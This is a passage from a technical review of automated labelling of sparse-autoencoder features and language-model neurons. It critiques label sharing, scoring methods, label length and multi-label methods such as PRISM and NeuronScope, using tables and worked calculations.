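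Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The same trend appeared in a separate collection of smaller SAEs of seven designs. Feature absorption is one possible cause, since a larger SAE has more specific features that can activate in place of the general ones. The lower sensitivity may explain a little of the drop in clarity that Puri and colleagues found in a larger SAE.

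These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues tested only features with at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and dropped those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, so the sensitivity of most of those features is unknown.

### Labels that many features share

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked for identical labels in a public collection of 722 hand-labeled SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other.

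McCann also calculates how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Singling out one of *N* features takes log₂ *N* bits, or that many yes-or-no questions. If *n*<sub>a</sub> features have the label *a*, reading a feature's label provides on average

*I* = log₂ *N* − Σ<sub>a</sub> (*n*<sub>a</sub>/*N*) log₂ *n*<sub>a</sub>

bits. With four features and two labels, each used twice, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, because one more question is needed to choose between the two features with the same label. For the 722 features, the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.5 bits required. The missing 2.85 bits amount to choosing between about seven features. Even if the annotators had used their 235 labels equally often, the total would have been only 7.9 bits.

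The annotators often knew more than their labels conveyed. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and code, and some of those features seem to predict particular words such as "are". The labels averaged three words, too few to include these details. Longer formulas had solved the same problem for most of the neurons that Mu and Andreas studied.

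The 82.1% figure doesn't apply to SAE features in general. The features come from a study by Marks and colleagues of how language models carry out particular tasks, including making verbs agree with their subjects, and many are for grammatical number. Thirteen labels about singular or plural words account for 307 of the 722 features. Without those, 286 of the remaining 415 features (69%) still share a label, so grammatical number explains only part of the result. But these features also come from the task study, and features involved in the same task are more likely to resemble each other than features picked at random.

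The rate of sharing would also be higher than 82.1% if labels were matched by meaning rather than exact wording. McCann counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three different labels, although they mean nearly the same thing and together cover 41 features. The feature counts have a small discrepancy. The paper gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, a total of 747, and the single duplicate it mentions doesn't explain why only 722 remain.

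A more serious objection is that features in different layers may correctly share a label. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that many features pass through from one layer to the next, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers are highly similar. If a network carries the same information about plural nouns through several layers, the accurate label is the same in each. McCann is right that these are still distinct parts of the network, but a reader can tell them apart by their layer. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers.

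The objection doesn't apply to the other 46 labels, which are shared only within a single layer. For example, ten features at one place in a network are labelled "she", and nine at one place are labelled "he". The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places, so many of them must share a place too. Some of these features could be duplicates that deserve the same label. Judging by the notes, others seem to differ in ways that a longer label could describe.

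### Testing a label against neighbouring features

When two features share a label but activate on different passages, a detection test can reveal the shared label if the negatives for one feature include passages that activate the other. Random negatives rarely do, so the practical problem is the choice of passages. McCann argues that detection scores can't reveal shared labels, and proves that if two features have the same label and activate on exactly the same test passages, any score calculated from the label and the activations must be the same for both. But this proof covers only features that behave identically in the test, where there is no difference for a better label to describe.

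McCann's proposed discrimination score uses those passages. For a feature *f*, the method first finds the *k* other features whose activations overlap most with those of *f*, measured by intersection over union. For each neighbour *g*, it takes pairs of passages, one that activates *f* but not *g* and one that activates *g* but not *f*. The scorer uses the label of *f* to estimate how likely each passage is to activate *f*. The score is the share of pairs in which the passage that activates *f* gets the higher estimate.

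Suppose one feature activates on chess endgames and another on chess openings, and both have the label "chess". Random passages seldom mention chess, so the label gets a detection score near 1 for each feature. In a discrimination test, the scorer has to choose between a passage about a rook endgame and one about the Sicilian Defence. Both fit "chess" equally well, so the scorer can only guess, and the label scores about 0.5. The label "chess endgames" would score 1 on both tests for the first feature. Two features that always activate together would produce no such pairs of passages, so the method would not penalize them for sharing a label.

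McCann estimates that, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the score would take about 32 times as much work as a detection score. That seems too high, because 32 pairs contain only 64 passages to judge, and a detection test commonly uses 100 or more. Finding the neighbours adds some work, but the activations were already recorded during labelling.

McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which takes less compute. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then fall to less than 0.01. But this correction would penalize features in different layers for having the same correct label, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" instead. The discrimination score has neither fault if the neighbours come from the same layer.

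McCann proposed these scores without trying them on any labels. McCann also predicts that labels written by language models are shared at least as often as those in the human collection, and that explainers selected for high detection scores will drift towards generic labels, but tests neither prediction. The closest evidence comes from Delisle and Tan's experiment, which also took its hard negatives from neighbouring features. The average of 0.68 is well above the 0.5 expected from labels that fit a feature and its neighbours equally well, so machine-written labels distinguish between similar features to some extent.

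## What does a more specific label gain and lose?

A more specific label fits fewer inputs. That usually raises its precision and lowers its recall. For EleutherAI's "stop" feature, with 60 activations after "don't" and 40 after "won't" among 1,000 uses of the word, three labels compare as follows:

| Label | Words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
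| "stop" after "don't" | 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether specificity conflicts with coverage depends on how long the label can be. The explainer has to give up either precision or recall if it is limited to three words, but it can have both with five.

Few features are this easy to label completely. Suppose that a feature's most common trigger accounts for half of its activations, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on. A label that names *k* triggers has a recall of 1 − (½)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 for one to four triggers. Each added trigger lengthens the label by about the same amount but adds half as much recall as the one before, so any label short enough to be readable omits some triggers.

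In practice, explainers often leave out a condition. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned labels into regular expressions (exact text-search patterns). The researchers then compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. The proportion of broad labels may be higher across all features, because the check covered only some of them, and labels that convert easily into search patterns tend to be about particular words.

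The paper gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collected text follows "Hello", the explainer has no evidence that "Hello" matters, and the label "Tom" will get a perfect score.

### Strong examples or a mixture

The examples given to the explainer affect how specific the label is. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, using a set of more than 500 features. The median scores were:

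| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Activations from every range of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels based on the strongest examples were shorter and more specific. They were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more active ones, especially those with weak activations. The other labels also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. These gains and losses partly cancel out, so the medians differ by only a few hundredths.

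The scores of individual labels can change much more. Random examples raised the fuzzing score for the buffer and Buffy feature from 0.80 to 0.95, but lowered the score for the food and leftovers feature from 0.89 to 0.57. The food feature's label became so broad that it would fit most English sentences.

It isn't clear that a label should cover the weak activations. EleutherAI reports that they tend to be less related to the concept the feature seems to stand for, especially in smaller SAEs. If so, "food" may be the better label even though it misses some activations. But Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that more than 98% of activations fall below the top range, so someone who looks up a feature because it was active on a particular passage will usually be looking at one of these.

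The test also favours broad labels, because its active passages come from the whole activation range and its inactive ones are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not have revealed what the narrow labels missed. Using hard negatives instead of random inactive passages would probably have helped the narrow labels.

Giving the explainer more examples has limited benefits. Going from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, but with 60 it was 0.73. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, prompting the explainer to reason step by step made its labels vaguer because it focused on irrelevant details.

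A label can also be specific in one respect and vague in another. One label in the study by Paulo and colleagues describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identifies the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection because such verbs also occur in many passages that don't activate the feature.

### Nineteen labels that failed

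Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand how often Delphi gets the balance wrong. They took the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, and obtained a Delphi label and a human label for each. A good label had to account for most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Delphi's label failed at least one of these requirements for 19 features (38%):

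| Main problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, although the feature is better explained by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that actually responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong labels used 89 words to list days of the week and other expressions of time. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe the pattern as temporal information in formal event announcements, which is much shorter and which they consider more useful.

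The 38% comes from a sample of 50, so the rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The figure also depends on requirements that Delphi was not designed to meet. The standard prompt doesn't include the tokens that a feature promotes or a question about the feature's effect on the output.

### Delphi, an agent and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these problems. It used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and could look at activations of different strengths, write test passages, and force a feature to activate while the model under study generated text. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word alone would activate it, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the cost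 of a label in Paulo and colleagues' setup, which is about $0.0002.

Experienced interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia and their own experiments on the features. All three kinds of label were scored on 27 features, with these average results:

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
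| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The study's summary compares the experts' 58% with the agent's 82% and Delphi's 84%. This exaggerates the difference, because the 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The experts' average was 67.6%, which is still far below the other two.

The agent's investigations did not improve its scores, although Parkhamchuk and Payne thought some of its labels were better than Delphi's. They also found that the agent's labels became more like Delphi's as they revised its instructions, because labels in that style scored higher. On feature 7, the agent suspected polysemanticity and ran five rounds of tests on four theories. It then tried 45 rewordings in a row without investigating the feature further, for an improvement of about 2%. The final label had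 an embedding score of 73.1%.

An improvement of that size may not reflect a better label. If wording alone can move a score by a point or two, the best of 45 versions will usually beat the first, even if all of them describe the feature equally well. When *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reworded labels without changing their meaning, detection scores stayed fairly consistent, but fuzzing scores did not. In the study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

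### Messy features or a confused scorer?

Many features may have no simple description, so an accurate label has to be complicated. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest this as another reason for the human labels' low scores, besides the scorer's trouble with qualifications.

Delphi's label for the "so far" feature scored 97.5%, while the fuller human label scored 59%. This gap is strong evidence of a problem with the scorer. If half of the test passages were active, as is usual, a score of 97.5% means that the scorer accepted at least 95% of the active passages as examples of "so far". Those passages also fit the human label, which covers "so far", "thus far" and "to date". A scorer that applied the human label correctly would have done about as well with it as with Delphi's, unless many of the inactive passages happened to contain "thus far" or "to date". Most of the 38-point drop must therefore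 come from how the scorer used the human label.

The human label is 21 words long and specifies which word in each phrase activates the feature. That detail doesn't help in a detection test, where the scorer judges whole passages. A label such as "'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'" covers the same phrases in seven words and would probably be easier to apply. Neither label could improve much on Delphi's, which scored only 2.5 points below perfect.

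There is also evidence that some features are harder to label than others. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by the share of activations that came from the feature's most common token. They call a feature narrow if this share is at least half and diffuse if it is below a tenth. The table shows the average of the three scores for each kind of label, and the average when the best label is chosen for each feature:

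| Share from the commonest token | Features | Best label | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (narrow) | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Less than 10% (diffuse) | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Scores were lower for diffuse features whoever wrote the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne treat the "best" figures as an upper limit and suggest that SAE quality is the limiting factor. But these figures are only the best of three attempts, judged by the same scorer, and three of the four groups contain five features each. Diffuse features may also score lower because the scorer can't recognize them by looking for a single word. Nor are diffuse features necessarily polysemantic. A feature for politeness would activate on many different tokens and still represent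 one concept, while a feature for both kinds of cookie would be polysemantic even though most of its activations came from one token.

Diffuse features can't explain the gap between the human labels and the others. Narrow features are the easiest to describe in a few words, so if diffuseness caused the gap, the human labels should have come closest to the best labels on narrow features. Instead, they were about 22 points behind on narrow features and 17 points behind on diffuse ones. The study's figures also don't support its claim that the differences between methods grow as features become more diffuse.

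The embedding scores also suggest that the experts understood the features. An embedding model doesn't have to apply a rule, and on this measure the human labels scored almost as high as the others (85.9% against 87.5%). The human labels must have named roughly the right subjects, although an embedding score is a poor test of whether their qualifications were correct.

Labels written by people don't always score badly. Paulo and colleagues collected human labels for 100 features and found a median detection score of 0.74, the same as for labels by Llama 3.1 70B. The human labels scored higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29). The low scores in the later study probably have more to do with the requirement that labels cover edge cases and effects on the output than with who wrote them. For one feature, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This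 label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. To use the expert's label, the scorer would have to infer what the model was about to predict, which is much harder than looking for a kind of text.

Some features match no natural concept but can still be described well. In *DECODE*, an expert found a feature that activates on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. The expert judged this an incoherent way to divide up the words. But "words starting with 'sta' except 'state'" is a short and apparently accurate label, and a computer program could easily apply it.

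The results suggest that the experts' labels scored lower mostly because the scorer handles qualified labels poorly, while differences between features explain why some are hard for every method. The study covers only 27 features from one layer of one model, which is too few to show how much each cause matters in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote all the automated labels and graded every label, so labels in its own style may have scored higher. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same human labels to a different scorer, and by rewriting them in plainer words without changing which inputs they fit.

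### Do longer labels score higher?

The usual scores do not account for a label's length. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter labels more useful and plan to include length in future measures. Without a limit on length, a label could match its feature perfectly by listing everything that activates it. La Rosa and Gilpin make this point about logical formulas, where the highest possible IoU approaches 1 as the permitted length grows. Researchers usually limit formulas to about three concepts so that people can read them. In Mu and Andreas's experiments, the gains from adding concepts levelled off after ten for image neurons but continued past 30 for neurons in the language network.

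The gains are smaller for labels in ordinary English. Zhang and Wang gave the explainer three word limits for the same 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. A language model then used each label to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would put all three in the right order 17% of the time.

| Word limit in the prompt | Actual average length | Passages ranked correctly |
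|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23 words | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29 words | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35 words | 60.2% |

The explainer exceeded the lowest word limit and used little more than half of the highest. Twelve extra words improved the result by about three percentage points.

Zhang and Wang also looked separately at the features that account for the largest share of an SAE's total activation, whose labels tend to score lower than the rest. A higher word limit did not help these labels more than the others, as it should have if they scored poorly only because they were too short to mention every trigger. A higher limit can't help if the examples don't include the missing triggers, or if the explainer uses the extra words to elaborate on the trigger it has already named.

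Comparing different features makes long labels look misleadingly bad. Among the features with the largest shares of activation, low-scoring labels averaged 23.9 words and high-scoring ones 22.3, probably because explainers write more when the examples are hard to summarize.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested the opposite change, a ten-word limit, with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers. Simulation scores fell for features of Apertus-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, but hardly changed for the much smaller Pythia-160M. The effect on detection is unclear because the text reports a fall for Apertus-8B, but the graph's caption calls the effect minimal.

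For a single feature, random variation can easily hide the effect of length on simulation scores. The same paper labelled one Pythia feature five times, using different samples of text. The labels were almost identical, all about equations and algebra, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

The principle of minimum description length, from information theory, is one way to decide whether extra words in a label are worthwhile. Under this principle, the best description takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the description and the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle to SAEs, but it counts the bits needed to transmit the active features, not the length of their labels.

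The "stop" example shows how the principle could apply to labels. Suppose each word of a label is chosen from 50,000 possible words, so specifying it takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Suppose also that the reader has the text and knows that the feature activates only on "stop". With the label "the word 'stop'", the reader still needs to know which 100 of the 1,000 uses activate the feature. Specifying them takes 464 bits, which is log₂ of the number of ways to choose 100 uses from 1,000. With the label "'stop' after 'don't'", the reader needs to know which 40 of the remaining 940 uses activate it.

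| Label | Bits for the label | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 47 | 464 | 511 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 47 | 235 | 282 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The words "or 'won't'" take 31 bits and save 235 bits of corrections. They would be worth including even if "won't" caused only four activations, which would take about 35 bits to correct, but not if it caused three, which would take about 27.

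This calculation favours longer labels as the body of text grows, because the number of corrections grows with the text while the length of a given label stays the same. With enough text, almost every trigger that occurs more than a handful of times per billion words would be worth naming. But readers don't have more time for labels when researchers collect more text, so the principle can be used to rank triggers by how many corrections they save, but not to decide how long a label readers will tolerate.

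## Do descriptions that list several concepts work better?

A single-concept label can miss some of a feature's triggers, so several recent methods sort the feature's activating examples into groups and describe each group separately. These methods seem to describe some neurons better than a single phrase does, but part of the reported gain comes from how researchers compare the labels. There is little sign of a gain for SAE features.

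### How PRISM writes five labels

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues give every feature five labels. They presented the method, PRISM, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Run web text through the network in passages of 512 tokens, average the feature's activation over each passage, and keep 1,000 passages spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
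2. Convert each passage into a vector with an embedding model, and sort the vectors into five groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places five centres and assigns every vector to the nearest one.
3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, the 20 passages in each group with the highest average activation, and ask for a short description of their common pattern.
4. Convert the five descriptions into vectors and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair.

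The average similarity over the ten pairs is the feature's "polysemanticity score". The name is misleading, because a high score means the five labels resemble each other and the feature is probably monosemantic. Kopf and colleagues define the score this way but describe it backwards at one point in their paper.

Sampling 1,000 passages makes a rare trigger much easier to find. A trigger that causes 5% of the sampled activations would appear in about 50 passages, compared with two of the 40 that Delphi's explainer usually reads. But k-means may not put those 50 passages in their own group, and a trigger that never produces a top-1% average will not appear at all.

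PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, labelling a million features would take a single processor 17 years.

### Five labels against one

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts about it. They then ran these and 1,000 random passages through the network. The score is the AUROC (another name for AUC), which here is the chance that a generated text activates the feature more than a random passage does. They tested about 60 features from each of four models. The table compares PRISM with whichever single-label method did best on each model:

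| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE | Gemma 2 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-label method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The single labels for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's from 2023, and those for Gemma 2 are Neuronpedia's.

The best of five scores will usually beat a single score even if the labels mean nothing, so this may explain some of the increase from 0.64 to 0.85 on GPT-2 XL. In a check reported in the paper's preprint, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), the researchers reassigned the labels to neurons at random. The random labels scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as one of OpenAI's real labels (0.64).

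Sampling noise explains much of that. With only ten generated texts, the score of an irrelevant label varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((10 + 1000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1000)) ≈ 0.09

and the best of five such scores averages about 0.61.

Kopf and colleagues also varied the number of groups. PRISM already scored 0.75 with one group, which gives one label, so about half of its lead over OpenAI's labels must come from differences other than the number of labels, such as a newer explainer and a wider choice of examples. Going from one label to five raised the best score by another 0.10. Choosing the best of five random labels added 0.13, so selection alone could explain the whole increase, although it may add less when scores are already high.

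The average label's score fell from 0.75 with one group to 0.65 with five. Kopf and colleagues explain that more groups isolate finer patterns but also split coherent ones. The average matters because someone reading five labels can't tell which is best.

A fairer comparison would let the single-label method write five labels too. Researchers would choose each method's best label on one set of texts and score it on another. The closest existing baseline uses PRISM's prompt to generate one label from the five passages that activate the feature most strongly, but its published result for GPT-2 XL appears to be a mistake. The figures are identical to those for GPT-2 Small, and they include a share of 11.86%, which is 7 out of the 59 features that only the GPT-2 Small sample has.

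The size of PRISM's lead also depends on which model writes the test texts. When DeepSeek R1 replaced Gemini, the best-of-five score on GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to 0.71. With Phi-4 it was 0.61, and with Qwen3 32B it was 0.58, which is no better than the best of five irrelevant labels. OpenAI's labels also scored lower with these models (0.54–0.60), so PRISM stayed ahead, but by as little as 0.04.

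On the Gemma 2 SAE, even the best of PRISM's five labels scored below all three single-label methods tested. For 62% of these features, none of PRISM's labels led to texts that activated the feature more, on average, than random passages did. This may be because PRISM averages activations over whole passages, while an SAE feature is often active on only one or two tokens. Averaging would make PRISM's examples unrepresentative and its test insensitive. But Neuronpedia's labels scored better on the same test, so the test alone can't explain PRISM's low scores.

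### What the scores reward

A label that is too narrow can still score well on a test based on generated texts, like the clarity score. This favours PRISM, since each of its labels describes only one group of passages. More importantly, the test doesn't measure whether the five labels together cover the feature's activations.

The hypothetical feature for Socrates and Los Angeles shows the consequence. Suppose that a quarter of its activations come from Socrates, that a correct label scores 1 on generated texts, and that an irrelevant one scores 0.5:

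| Labels | Best score | Average score | Recall of the whole list | Precision of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Los Angeles; Socrates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Los Angeles; Socrates; three irrelevant labels | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | very low |

Adding a label for the second concept the feature responds to improves neither the best score in the list nor the average, even though the purpose of a list is to cover that concept. Irrelevant labels also don't lower the best score. To measure these differences between lists, researchers have to join the labels with "or" and test the result as one label.

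Many of PRISM's labels are broad. The preprint's examples for GPT-2 XL include "Infants, food, and crafting" and a label that includes customer service, religious figures, golf rules and summer camps. Grouping the examples first did not guarantee one concept per group. The passages in these groups had little in common, so the explainer listed their subjects.

A small human study gives some support to the similarity score. For each of eight features, seven students from outside the project read the five groups of passages, described each group, and rated how similar their five descriptions were, from 0 to 1. Their average rating for one GPT-2 XL neuron was 0.40, and PRISM's score was 0.38. They rated two Gemma features at 0.90 and 0.80, and PRISM's scores for these were also high. Kopf and colleagues report strong agreement overall.

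However, the students worked from groups that PRISM had already made, so they could confirm that the descriptions differed, but not that the feature had five triggers or that another grouping of the passages would be worse. For one of the Gemma features, all five labels were about time and differed only in context, so a single label would have been enough.

### NeuronScope

PRISM groups passages before labelling them, whereas *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, writes descriptions first and then groups them. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly, keeping every plausible pattern, and splits these into "atomic" statements, each with a single condition for activation. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups statements with similar meanings, and the statement nearest the centre of each group becomes a draft label. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups,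 so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance, and it can leave isolated statements ungrouped.

The last stage refines each label using feedback from the neuron's activations. Each label gets a simulation score, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator. GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates. The best one goes into the next round, for up to five rounds.

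The paper tests 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models, choosing those that activate most often. Averaged over the layers, the results were:

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Refinement raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. But the lists in both columns are the same length, because refinement rewords labels without adding or removing any. The experiment only compares NeuronScope with and without its last stage, so it doesn't test the paper's claim of an advantage over methods that write a single description. Refinement also keeps the best of up to 40 candidates, judged by the same score that the paper reports, so part of the gain may come from that selection.

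The comparison between NeuronScope and an outside method shows labels for five neurons of Llama 3.1 8B but no scores. One neuron responds to the names of American towns, including Corvallis, Auburn, Stillwater and Rolla. The other method's single label lists eight of these towns and includes the observation that a university often appears in the context. NeuronScope gives three labels, which cover the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any populated place in the world.

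The third label covers every mention of Rolla as a town and everything that fits the second label, so the list does not describe three separate triggers. Joined with "or", the three labels mean little more than "any town", which is far too broad if the neuron responds only to some towns. All eight towns have universities, so "American university towns" is probably a better description than the whole list.

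Refinement can also make a label too specific. One neuron responds to words such as "series", "combo" and "succession", but one of its refined labels is about pairing two items from a video game. The examples must have included a passage about that game, but nothing suggests that the neuron has a separate trigger for it.

A list can also omit a trigger that an earlier stage identified. In the paper's worked example, the first description of a neuron is about words such as "calculate" and "compute". Two statements about calculation remain after the splitting stage, but none of the six final labels mentions calculation. Two of the six describe the start of a comment in computer code.

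### Several labels for vision neurons

Researchers who study image networks have been combining concepts for longer, and their methods, such as Mu and Andreas's formulas, often score the combination as a whole. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" (an example from *Beyond Top Activations*, 2025). The weights can show that one concept activates the neuron more strongly than another. They score the sum by using it to predict activations on new images, so an irrelevant concept with a large weight makes the predictions worse.

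Methods that write free text usually score labels one at a time. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) use a captioning model to describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and have GPT-3.5 summarize the captions as five candidate labels. An image generator then makes pictures of each candidate, and the neuron's activations on these pictures help rank the candidates. The standard version keeps one label. A variant keeps several, but drops the lower-ranked label when two labels have a cosine similarity above 0.81.

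Bai and colleagues give only examples of the variant, and these show that extra labels don't always name extra triggers. One neuron received labels for polka dots and metal textures, plus a note that the textures are mostly black and white. If the neuron requires black and white, the coloring is a condition that must be met along with the others (an AND), not another trigger that works by itself (an OR). Readers can't tell which it is unless the list says how its items combine.

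Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what grouping adds in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They take the 20 images that most strongly activate a neuron, crop them to the active region, and group the crops. An image-and-text model then labels each group with two concepts from a fixed list. To test each label, they use an image generator to make pictures of the concept. The label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so the second label was probably wrong.

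On a ResNet-50 image classifier, the average activation rate was 86% for the full method and 58% for CLIP-Dissect, which writes single labels. But Ji and colleagues discard every label whose rate is below the initial average before they calculate the final average, which necessarily raises it. They also leave out neurons whose strong activations don't stand out from the rest. The average was 73% without the step that checks and discards labels, and 82% when only grouping was removed. Grouping therefore adds only about five percentage points by this measure, which doesn't account for coverage.

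### Splitting one concept into many

A method that always produces five labels will do so even for a monosemantic feature. One of PRISM's examples from the GPT-2 Small SAE may be such a case. Its labels include "A person's name containing 'ib'", which scored 0.89, and one about IBM and cystic fibrosis, which scored 0.99. "IBM" and "fibrosis" also contain those letters, so the feature may just respond to "ib". The labels look unrelated because they describe what the passages are about.

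PRISM is prone to this mistake because its embedding model represents the subject of a whole passage, including everything that has no effect on the feature. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) instead groups examples by what the neuron itself reads. Each example gets the vector

*e* = *h* ⊙ *w*

where *h* is the vector that the neuron receives at the activating token, *w* is the neuron's list of input weights, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Apart from a constant, the entries of *e* add up to the number that determines the neuron's activation. Two passages on different subjects are therefore close together if they activate the neuron through the same entries.

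Foote tried this on GPT-2 Small with up to 100 strongly activating examples per neuron. Compared with grouping by *h* alone, the average distance between examples in the same group fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The groups are tighter and further apart, but this doesn't prove that they match concepts better.

Foote's method does not fix the number of groups in advance. It merges the closest groups until the distance between them passes a threshold of 0.5. One neuron ended up with six groups, two of which were about numbers of events. Another had a main trigger that outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1. Requiring five groups for every neuron would merge some of the first neuron's groups and split the second neuron's main trigger. The order of the merges also shows which groups are similar, so a labeller can decide whether "numbers of events"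 should be one item or two. However, the choice of threshold still affects how finely the method divides concepts.

Ji and colleagues choose the number of groups with the silhouette score. For each example, this is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other examples in its own group and *b* is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. The number of groups with the highest average score wins. This works only for two or more groups, because with one group there is no *b*. A method that relies on it needs a separate rule for deciding that a feature has a single concept. Lee, Kwon and colleagues, in *SPICE*, a method for vision neurons presented in 2026, also criticize fixed numbers of groups and set the number automatically for each neuron.

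One possible rule is to check whether the groups are clearer than chance would produce. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compares the silhouette score of a neuron's image patches with scores from randomized data. The idea is sound, but the randomization rotates all the vectors together, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the same groups get the same silhouette score. A better comparison would use artificial data with a single cluster of the same overall spread, or examples from features known to be monosemantic.

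Gupta and Kumar also check whether the groups match the image categories. Their baseline works for this check, because shuffling the group assignments breaks the link between groups and categories. But a neuron that responds only to dogs would also pass if its groups matched different breeds.

### When is another label worth adding?

A list that simply describes each example separately will fail on new examples, so researchers should set some aside before they form the groups. But a test on new examples is not enough by itself. Suppose that a feature activates in one of 10,000 passages, and that an extra label covers 2% of its activations but also fits 1% of the inactive passages. In a balanced detection test, adding the label can raise the score by

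½(0.02 − 0.01) = 0.005

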